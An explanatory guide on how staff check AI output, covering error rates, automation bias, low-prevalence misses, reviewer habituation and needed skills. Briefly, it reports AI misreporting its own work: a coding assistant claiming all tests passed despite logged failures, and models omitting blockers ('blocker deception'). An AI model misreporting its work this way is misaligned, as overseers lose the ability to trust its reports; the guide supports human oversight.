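# Preparing staff to check AI outputs: skills, training, supervision and time for review

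## What checking AI output involves

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft reports, write program code, read medical scans and sort case files. Some of the results contain errors, so a person has to check each one before anyone uses it. This check is called *review*, and the *reviewer* is the member of staff who decides whether to use, correct or reject the output. Reviewers need not have that job title. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, mentions an executive assistant who drafts itineraries and briefings with AI and has caught enough faults that she now sets time aside for checking (*Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, The Conversation, republished by the Kansas Press Association, 2026). Like most people in her position, the assistant also has *delivery work*, the work on which an employer mainly judges a person, such as cases closed, features shipped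 or patients seen.

Checking AI output has become a bigger task because AI systems now take on much longer jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A reviewer who receives several days' work often cannot check it by redoing it, but accepting it unchecked is not a solution either. In October 2026, OpenAI's coding agents needed no human help on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, according to company estimates reported in EconoTimes's *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

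### One briefing, from draft to rework

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, illustrates the whole checking process with an office example. An analyst must deliver a one-page briefing with figures from three companies' filings. The job takes ninety minutes by hand. One analyst reads an AI draft against the filings, finds and fixes two wrong figures, and finishes in thirty-four minutes. A colleague with the same draft reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes.

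The case is a thought experiment and its minutes are invented. But Lijo later used the same kind of briefing in an experiment with AI models as reviewers, so its contents are concrete. It gives revenue, net income and operating margin for each company, nine figures in all.

A wrong figure in a draft looks like any other number. In the experiment, Lijo planted five kinds of error: a figure from an out-of-date period, a year-to-date total in place of the quarter's, another company's figure, transposed digits, and a margin with the wrong numerator. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes the general point that AI can generate plausible scientific papers, but a checker has to establish whether they are reliable and can't tell from how they read. The *error rate*, or *q*, is the share of outputs that, before any review, contain an error that matters.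 Lijo counts an error as one that matters if the person who owns the task would send the work back because of it. So *q* depends on both the draft and its use, since a slip that nobody minds in rough notes may be serious in a board paper.

The analyst next decides what to check, a step that people often get wrong. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI results at least sometimes, and 11% said they did so when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. These were members of the public describing their own habits, and staff under a company policy may behave differently. Kelley and colleagues point out that suspicion doesn't prompt a check when the only errors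 are hard to spot. Most readers of the briefing would question a revenue figure that was a thousand times too large, but not one taken from the same quarter of last year.

Checking a random sample does not depend on suspicion, but it can miss errors. Suppose the analyst checks three of the nine figures, and two of the nine are wrong. The analyst has a 58% chance of finding at least one wrong figure and an 8% chance of finding both. If the report had ninety figures and two were wrong, three checks would find an error only about 7% of the time. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) reports this pattern in experiments with sets of true and false claims. A partial check was least informative when a document was largely correct with only a few errors, and it became less informative as the document grew. The experiments assumed that the checker judges every sampled claim perfectly, so the results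 for real reviewers should be worse.

The analyst then compares the output with evidence. To check a revenue figure, the analyst opens the company's filing, finds the correct statement, line and period, and compares the two numbers. To check a margin, the analyst also redoes the division. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), workers in Kenyan and Nigerian small businesses described similar routines. They used the AI tool for drafting but turned to a search engine, statutes or government reports for facts, and they ran into trouble when the references in an AI answer led nowhere. The choice of evidence matters a great deal. One university student in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) treated agreement between different AI responses as a form of checking. Two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is much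 weaker support for a figure than the filing itself.

A reviewer can reach the wrong decision in two directions. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer detects, and a *false alarm* is a correct output that the reviewer rejects or needlessly changes. Researchers use *over-reliance* for accepting AI output that is wrong and *under-reliance* for rejecting or discounting output that is right. An error that passes review and reaches the people who use the output is an *escaped error*. If each faulty output contains one error, the share of outputs that carry an escaped error is

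*q* × (1 − catch rate).

With an error rate of 10% and a catch rate of 80%, ten of every hundred briefings are faulty and the reviewer misses two of them. The formula overstates the performance of a reviewer who finds one of two wrong figures and stops, because it counts the faulty briefing as caught even though the reviewer passed on an error.

In Lijo's experiment, all 20 reviews that looked at a line exposing the error corrected the figure, and all 16 wrong figures that got through were in reviews that never looked at such a line. People, by contrast, also miss errors in material they have in front of them, partly through *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output over other available evidence.

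If the analyst corrects the draft, the correction also needs checking. Feigh describes finding an error as the start of another round of fixing and rechecking, and cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake the more work it took. The last step is *sign-off*, in which a named person accepts responsibility for the output and that acceptance is recorded. In some lines of work, sign-off is also a legal duty.

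The colleague who finished in six minutes has signed off on two wrong figures. Correcting them will require *rework*, the human time later spent on repairing an escaped error, often by a different person. *AI Debt*, an article on the hidden costs of AI adoption, likens unchecked output to a loan with a principal and an interest rate, often repaid by someone other than the borrower. Survey figures give a rough idea of how much time is involved. According to the University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, researchers at BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab found that 40% of US workers had received "workslop", AI-made content that looks good but lacks substance, from their peers in the past month. Each instance took the recipient almost two hours to resolve. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* adds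 that 18% of such work goes from staff to their managers and 16% from managers to their teams or higher up. Workslop is a looser idea than an escaped error, and these are recipients' own estimates. Still, if the two wrong figures take about two hours to correct, that is roughly four times the twenty-eight minutes the colleague saved.

None of this shows in the colleague's own record, which contains a finished briefing and a very short completion time. To see it, an organisation needs an *audit*, a look back over a sample of outputs and reviews to find what the reviewers missed. It can also put a *seeded error*, a known mistake, into the work to measure or train reviewers, as Lijo did with the five kinds of wrong figure.

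### Why checking differs from producing

*Verification burden* is Feigh's term for the time and mental energy people spend deciding whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. It reflects an older problem, which the cognitive engineer David Woods described in 1985 as a double bind between responsibility and authority. A worker who hands part of a job to a system remains responsible for the whole job, and then has to make an effort to regain control of the part handed over. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) uses "verification burden" in a more organisational sense, for the extra labour that appears when checking AI text, rather than writing it, limits how much an organisation can produce.

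Feigh's main argument is that reviewers have difficulty knowing when to stop checking. A person who writes the briefing by hand knows roughly when it is done, because nine figures are on the page, each from a filing the writer has just read. A reviewer does not know whether the draft contains an error, where it might be or what form it might take. After eight figures prove correct, the ninth may still be wrong, and even a draft with nine correct figures may omit something, such as a restatement of earlier results. The reviewer therefore has to choose a stopping point with little help from the draft. Feigh compares this with airport security screening, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they come to assume that rare things are absent.

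People also know less about a text they have checked than one they have written. Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies in which people remembered material they had produced far better than material they had only read. A reviewer starts without the writer's memory of where an awkward figure came from. Checking also gives little sense of progress, since an hour of it may establish only that nothing was wrong. Feigh notes that people gradually become less vigilant when a system is usually right.

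Checking may also be slower than producing, depending on the work. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing somebody else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing one, because the reviewer must reconstruct the author's logic before judging it. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) expects lawyers' duty to verify by hand to cancel much of the gain from AI, often leaving negligible net value. Neither paper supports its argument with timings. The timings that Lijo takes from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, suggest that checking is faster. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a result, or 27% as long. But the 109 minutes is how long graders took, and GDPval assumes that their review misses nothing.

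*The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with regulated firms, offers a way to reconcile these claims. Checking a field copied from a document takes much less work than copying it, so an AI tool is worthwhile even if a person reviews every output. When the output is a judgement, checking it takes nearly as much work as making it, and the tool is not worthwhile. The briefing is closer to the first case. If it also included a judgement about which of the three companies was the safest investment, the analyst would have to think the question through, and most of the saving would be lost.

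### What a reviewer needs

Feigh concludes that workers who remain accountable for AI-assisted output need time, training and authority to verify it. The briefing shows why, and shows that they also need access to the evidence behind the output. The analyst who took thirty-four minutes knew how to read a filing and had the filings, the authority to change the draft and the time to check it.

Suppose this analyst has never learned to read a quarterly filing, which often prints a three-month column beside a year-to-date column. The draft mistakenly gives the year-to-date revenue, and the analyst finds that number in the filing and ticks it off without noticing the error. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes the underlying problem: people who don't know what a sound answer looks like can't judge an output or recognise that something has failed. The students in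 *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* strongly endorsed verification but reported less growth in their ability to evaluate accuracy. These are self-reports from a university, but the gap between carrying out a check and being able to judge the result is the same.

Without the filings, a skilled analyst can only judge whether the numbers look reasonable, and all five of Lijo's error types can pass that test. *Reading Decisions Before Spans* (2026) gives an example from software, in which a coding assistant reports that all tests passed while its execution log records two failures. A developer can see the conflict at once by checking the log, but even an experienced one cannot detect it from the report alone. For the same reason, *The Checking Problem* advises buyers of AI tools to ask whether they can trace a tool's citations to their source.

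A reviewer who lacks authority can find errors and still be unable to stop them. The analyst finds both wrong figures, but the approval screen offers no way to reject a draft, or a manager has promised the page for noon and sends it anyway. *Beyond the Principle* (Ozturk and Hartzel, 2026), a study of eight organisations that use generative AI, treats human review as a way of allocating decision rights, accountability and points of intervention. If an organisation makes the analyst accountable without giving them the right to reject the draft, it gets a sign-off but the errors remain. Open Forum's *welcome to workslop* describes the human reviewer as someone who is responsible for the outcome and has the authority to overturn it.

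Of the four, time is the easiest to lose, because it can shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. *Review capacity* is the number of hours qualified staff have for review in a given period. An analyst with two free hours a day can check three briefings at thirty-four minutes each. If AI drafts ten a day and all ten must go out, the analyst has about two and a half minutes for each of the other seven, less than even the hasty colleague spent. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-made teaching materials in a university course, recommends that departments count checking in staff workloads and log the time it takes, so that they can notice a decline in checking before students receive the results.

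## Why people miss errors in AI output

A reviewer who has the filings open, knows how to read them, and has plenty of time can still pass a wrong figure. Psychologists who study automation sort such mistakes by what the system did. In a *commission error*, the system gives wrong advice and the person follows it, as when an analyst accepts a wrong revenue figure from an AI draft. In an *omission error*, the system fails to flag a problem and the person misses it too, as when the draft leaves out a restatement of last year's results and the analyst doesn't notice. The omission is harder to avoid because no line in the draft is wrong.

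Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and *complacency*, in which people with several tasks stop closely monitoring the automated one. They concluded that the two problems overlap, that attention plays a central part in both, and that both affect experts as well as beginners. When someone reviews AI output, their attention can fail because they start from the AI's answer, stop searching too early, are thinking about other work, or have grown used to seeing correct outputs. These failures often occur together, but they leave different evidence and don't all have the same remedy.

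### Starting from the AI's answer

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An analyst who reads "revenue: 4.2 billion" before opening the filing tends to look for that number and stop once they find it, even if it is in the wrong column.

In a 2023 experiment, radiologists graded mammograms much less accurately when the AI suggestion they saw was wrong, even if they were very experienced. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures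 were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

The effect would probably be a different size in a clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated and erred far more often than systems in use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The higher figure in each pair also includes the help of a correct suggestion, so the harm from a wrong suggestion, compared with reading alone, may be smaller than the gap between the two figures. People can also be misled by wrong advice they believe comes from a human. In another experiment Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

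People can also recognise the right answer and then act on the wrong one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, scored their grade for each breast image separately from their recommendation for the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong and the resident had graded the image correctly, the resident still changed the recommendation to match the AI in 19.4% of cases. Residents gave the wrong grade but the right recommendation in 4.3% of evaluations. An office reviewer would make the same mistake if they noticed that a figure differed from the filing but kept it, assuming there was a reason for the difference.

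In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane recommends that readers form their own view before they open the AI's output. He calls this the easiest protection against anchoring. His advice comes from practice, not a test, and it suits scans better than drafts, since a reviewer can't check a briefing without reading it. The analyst can still look up each figure in the filing before looking at the draft's figure.

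### Searching less when the AI finds nothing

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used eye-tracking to study how ten mammogram readers looked at images as well as what they decided about them. The readers came from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service and had a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious regions. The researchers had chosen a set in which the tool was wrong unusually often. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked healthy tissue in 14 others.

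For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate (sensitivity) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These misses are omission errors by people who had found many of the same cancers unaided.

The gaze data show that the AI affected how readers searched as well as what they decided. On the cancers that the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without. Taib and colleagues, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. But readings of cases with no AI marks took a median of 25 seconds, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, and over that time the difference comes to less than one fixation. That alone seems unlikely to explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Some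 readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

The gaze data showed a change in search only in cases where the tool was wrong, which is puzzling because the readers had no way of knowing which cases those were. If the lack of a mark makes people search less, they should also search less on healthy breasts that the tool leaves unmarked. The study had little chance of detecting this because it included only six such cases.

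In the 14 cases where the tool marked healthy tissue, the readers' median specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%, which is not what one would expect from Dratsch and colleagues' findings. AuntMinnie describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false finding without AI but only two did with it, although the tool had placed three marks. The marks carried suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and readers may have found such low scores reassuring. This tool left readers more to decide than Dratsch's display did, because it marked and scored places on the image instead of suggesting a complete answer.

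Radiologists can look at less of an image and still read it more accurately. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists were more accurate with AI support. They looked at lesions for longer, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their gaze covered less of the breast, 9.5% instead of 11.1%, according to HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography* (2025). Concentrating on the marked areas saves effort when the marks are right, but readers can miss a cancer outside them. Computer marks don't always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study with chest X-rays, they led readers to look at more of the lungs.

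AI also looks better in real screening than in the experiments that oversample AI errors. Sánchez reports that in MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading by two radiologists found 5.0. The readers in MASAI may well have missed some cancers because the AI did, but the AI helped them find more cancers than it caused them to miss. For other kinds of work, the eye-tracking study is best taken as a warning about lists of flagged items. A reviewer who receives a contract with four highlighted clauses will probably read those four closely and the others less closely than if nothing were highlighted.

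### Attention drawn away by other tasks

According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Most reviewers work under these conditions. For example, an analyst has unanswered messages and a deadline that visibly need work, while the AI draft looks finished. Practice alone did not overcome complacency in the studies Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, and they concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias. In a recent trial in Sánchez's review, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still reasoned worse when the AI's suggestions contained errors. This result is consistent with that conclusion, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

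Attention can also drift when a person has nothing else to do. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on half the screens for one group and on a tenth for the other. After a quarter of the screens, they reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. Participants were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and the group with rare targets missed more of them. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of that difference.

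In the letter-search experiment, people whose minds had wandered also took longer to decide that there was no T. A manager who sees that a reviewer spent twelve minutes on a draft therefore can't conclude that the reviewer was paying attention for all twelve. Searching for letters is far duller than reading a briefing, so minds may wander less in office work, but checking a long run of near-identical case files is closer to the experiment.

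### Habit formed by many correct outputs

A reviewer who has approved a long series of good outputs may begin to approve by habit. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this in public software projects where AI coding agents propose changes and human reviewers approve them, request changes or leave comments. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposals, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

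Between the first tenth and the last tenth of each reviewer's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes halved from 11.2% to 5.6%. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The rise in approvals was smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval rates rose for 52% of the reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for 20%.

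Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, but they also consider that the agents' code may have improved, giving the reviewers good reason to trust it more. The agents received updates during the period. The researchers ran several checks, and most of the results fit both explanations.

Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approval of the agents' code rose. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient in general, but they may have become more lenient toward the agents' code, or that code may have improved. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of less inspection, but reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is good. The median time between a proposal's arrival and its review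 grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the calendar date. This is the best evidence against the rival explanation, because the date should have mattered if updates had improved the code for everyone. It isn't decisive, since people who work with an agent for months may learn to give it clearer tasks and so receive better code.

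The data don't measure code quality, so they can't show whether reviewers are checking less well. An approval rate of 42% may be too high or too low, depending on how much of the code deserved approval. Seeding the code with errors of equal difficulty in months one and seven would help. If reviewers catch fewer of them in month seven, they are checking less well, even if the agents have improved.

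Trusting a tool more after good results can be reasonable. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for success. They bid an average of 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. These participants saw every failure, but a reviewer at work sees only the errors that someone catches, so a careless reviewer sees few errors and becomes more confident in the tool.

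### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, a tendency that Feigh mentions in airport screening and that psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005 the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested it with simulated baggage screening. When they cut the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found the effect with letters, road hazards and mammograms. It affects trained radiologists as well as airport screeners, and according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* it has proved hard to reduce.

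*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses signal detection theory to explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. The theory separates a person's ability to tell targets from non-targets, written *d*′, from how much evidence they require before reporting a target. When targets become rare, people's ability stays much the same, but they require more evidence.

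A simple model shows what this could mean for review. Suppose each output gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. This impression is a number that averages 0 for correct outputs and *d*′ for faulty ones, and varies around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer rejects an output when the number exceeds a threshold *k*. Then

catch rate = Φ(*d*′ − *k*)

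share of correct outputs rejected = Φ(−*k*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A reviewer who wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible, and minds both kinds equally, should set

*k* = *d*′/2 + ln((1 − *q*)/*q*)/*d*′.

The last term grows as the error rate *q* falls. With *d*′ = 2.5 and half of all outputs faulty, the best threshold is 1.25, and the reviewer catches 89% of the faulty outputs and rejects 11% of the correct ones. With 5% faulty, the best threshold rises to 2.43, and the reviewer catches only 53% of the faulty outputs and rejects fewer than 1% of the correct ones. The reviewer is equally able in both cases, and raising the threshold is a sensible response to rarer errors, but it is wrong for the organisation if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

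A more accurate AI can make its remaining errors harder to catch, though fewer errors usually escape overall. In Wolfe's experiment, participants missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, which is 3.5 misses per hundred bags. When only 1% of bags contained a target, they missed 30% of targets, which is 0.3 misses per hundred bags. Escaped errors increase only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. The danger is that an organisation measures its reviewers' catch rate while the AI is poor and assumes the rate stays the same after the AI improves.

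How strongly the effect applies to people who check text is uncertain, because most of the evidence comes from visual search. Feedback also seems to matter. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and on matching unfamiliar faces in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Face matching is the closer of the two tasks to comparing a figure with a filing, and office reviewers rarely get such prompt feedback. However, Dewis and colleagues found the effect without giving participants any feedback.

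It also adds to the doubts about the mammography experiments. In the eye-tracking study, 40 of the 60 cases were cancers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in North American screening at three or four per 1,000 women. The experiment therefore measured how wrong AI output affected readers who saw cancers often, and readers who rarely see one may miss more.

### Giving AI too little weight

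Reviewers can also trust AI too little, as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found among radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without an AI prediction, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Measured against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

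The radiologists did use the predictions, and their estimates moved closer to the AI's. On average, though, they became no more accurate. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy, so they had something to contribute that the AI lacked. The problem lay in how they combined the AI's evidence with their own. Agarwal and colleagues describe this with an equation:

log odds of disease, after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds from own reading)

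The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the AI's prediction is if the disease is present as if it is absent. For someone who combined the evidence correctly, *b* and *d* would both equal 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading. Suppose a radiologist's own reading gives a 20% chance of disease, and the AI's prediction is nine times as likely if the disease is present. Full weight on both would raise the estimate to 69%, but the radiologists' weights raise it to only 34%.

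Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting "automation neglect". On its own, underweighting would waste some of the AI's value but do no harm, because moving an estimate slightly in the right direction still improves it. The harm came from the radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. For example, an AI prediction of 30% may look like a mild warning because it is above the usual frequency of the disease, but it can be a reason for a radiologist who has already seen what the AI saw to lower their estimate. The radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the AI gave middling probabilities, and their accuracy fell. The AI helped them when it was confident that no disease was present, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

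Sánchez reports a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Under-reliance may also explain why access to GPT-4 made little difference. The physicians may have anchored on their own first impression instead of the AI's answer, and so dismissed correct suggestions. The trial did not test that explanation.

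These findings are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the average weight given to AI advice over all cases, whereas Dratsch and colleagues looked separately at cases where the advice was wrong. A person can give an AI too little weight in general and still give it too much when it confidently gives a wrong answer. The displays also differed. Dratsch's radiologists saw a finished grade from a system that had just been right ten times in a row, while Agarwal's saw a probability.

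More suspicion is therefore not always better. In the threshold model, a more suspicious reviewer has a lower threshold (*k*) but the same ability to tell faulty outputs from correct ones (*d*′). If 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, a reviewer who lowers the threshold from 2.43 to 1.25 catches about 18 more faulty outputs and rejects about 93 more correct ones. That is worthwhile only if missing an error does more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a correct output. To catch more errors without rejecting more correct outputs, the reviewer has to get better at telling them apart.

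## The skills reviewers need, and how they are lost

Reviewers need several skills to tell faulty outputs from correct ones, and a reviewer who lacks one will miss errors that the other skills can't catch. They need to know the task and how the particular AI system tends to fail. They also need a method for checking, good judgment about how sure to be, and the ability to raise an objection so that someone acts on it.

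### What each skill catches

A reviewer who knows the task can question a statement even when it agrees with all the evidence in front of them. Suppose one company in the analyst's briefing sold a third of its business a year ago, and the AI draft reports that revenue has since fallen by 30%. The figures match the filing and the calculation is correct. An analyst who understands company accounts would see that the draft compares the whole business with the part the company kept, which may have grown.

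The evidence a reviewer checks against can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for testing AI models, and found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. The researchers chose questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the share may be lower in the exam as a whole. Still, a checker who only compared AI answers with the official ones could have rejected correct work, and recognising the errors in the official answers took knowledge of physics.

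A reviewer also needs to know how the system fails, so they know where to look. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models did worse than their predecessor in two tests of whether a model mentions obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls "blocker deception". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the new models did about as well as the old one on most other tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its makers intend. A reviewer who followed only the overall results would have missed the change.

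Suppose the AI drafting the briefing can't open the third company's filing and takes the figures from a news report instead. Unless the draft includes a note about this, it looks just like one drawn from all three filings, and the analyst doesn't know which three figures to check first. An analyst who knows about this kind of failure can ask for a log of the files the AI opened, or check at least one figure from each source.

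In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

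The single-try figure applies to someone reading one polished answer, and it means a 2% to 4% chance of an error. The lower figure matters when the reviewer reasons from past success, because a model that handled last week's request correctly may fail on a slightly different version today. Small error rates also add up within a document. If each of the nine numbers in a briefing independently had a 97% chance of being right, all nine would be right only 76% of the time (0.97⁹).

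These rates don't carry over directly to office work, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. The kinds of error are more useful to a reviewer. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, so a figure that an AI read off a chart or a scanned page is worth checking early. The questions were easy for people, so a task seeming easy is a poor reason to skip a check.

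Reviewers can't discover some of a tool's failures from their own cases. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had independently evaluated it. An outside study of 38,455 hospital stays later found that the tool missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, which gave them little basis for judging its overall performance. Someone has to measure such failures across many cases and tell reviewers the results.

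Methodical checking catches errors that an expert would have no reason to suspect. For example, an AI-built spreadsheet might list sales for twelve branches but total only the first eleven. Each branch's figure is correct and the total looks plausible, so the reviewer finds the error only by adding the column again or reading the formula. Reviewers find other errors by tracing a source, as when a report cites a real court ruling for a point that the court rejected. With program code, they have to test *edge cases*, unusual inputs that the author may not have allowed for. A program that calculates employees' length of service may handle ordinary dates correctly but fail for someone who joined on 29 February.

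How much of this a reviewer does depends on how sure they feel. People are *well calibrated* if their confidence matches their results, so that they are right about nine times in ten when they feel 90% sure. An analyst who has read hundreds of American filings might approve a draft that says a Japanese company's first-quarter revenue covers January to March, when the company's financial year starts in April. The analyst could have found this out in a minute, but felt no doubt and so didn't look. A better calibrated analyst would have noticed that Japanese filings were unfamiliar.

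Finally, the reviewer has to state the objection and hold to it. In the simulation with radiology residents, some graded a case correctly but still made the recommendation that matched the AI's wrong estimate. The objection also has to persuade others. If the analyst writes "this margin looks high", a manager with a noon deadline may well send the page anyway. The manager would find it harder to ignore a note that the filing gives operating income of 310 million but the draft uses 340 million, which leaves out restructuring costs.

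Sánchez reports that Sokol, a writer on professional ethics, gives doctors similar advice. They should be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation for reasons other than that the system produced it, and they should record those reasons. The advice also matters legally, because a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or disregarding a right one.

### Whether experience protects

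Experience should improve most of these skills, and three studies have compared more and less experienced people who received both right and wrong AI advice. The table shows how often each group's final decision was correct.

| Task and group | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Breast imaging, early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Breast imaging, advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
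| Autism diagnosis, trainees | 68.8% | 0% |
| Autism diagnosis, trained clinicians | 56.3% | 66.7% |
| Judging tutors' praise, lay participants | 86.6% | 24.5% |
| Judging tutors' praise, trained tutors | 79.4% | 34.0% |

Experience helped most in breast imaging. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ten early-stage and ten advanced residents recommended next steps in 15 invented cases. Wrong AI estimates hardly affected the advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology. In cancer cases, early-stage residents chose correctly 92% of the time when the AI estimate was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong.

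The advanced residents were also better at recognising which estimates to trust. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong. For early-stage residents the medians were 4 and 3.

The cases may have made wrong estimates look easier to catch than they are. Residents read written descriptions of the images, so someone had already found and described the abnormality. The wrong estimates also differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. In Dratsch's experiment with actual mammograms, even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. Experience may protect people better when the evidence is clear than when they are still working out what they see.

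The autism study supports the same conclusion but is very small. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians four real case records each, two of them with an AI tool that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. The reported percentages imply that the tool was wrong in only ten decisions. Trainees got all four of theirs wrong, while trained clinicians got four of their six right. Trained clinicians were more confident than trainees, but confidence was high whether the tool was right or wrong. Unlike the residents' ratings of the AI, it would not have helped a manager identify which diagnoses to question.

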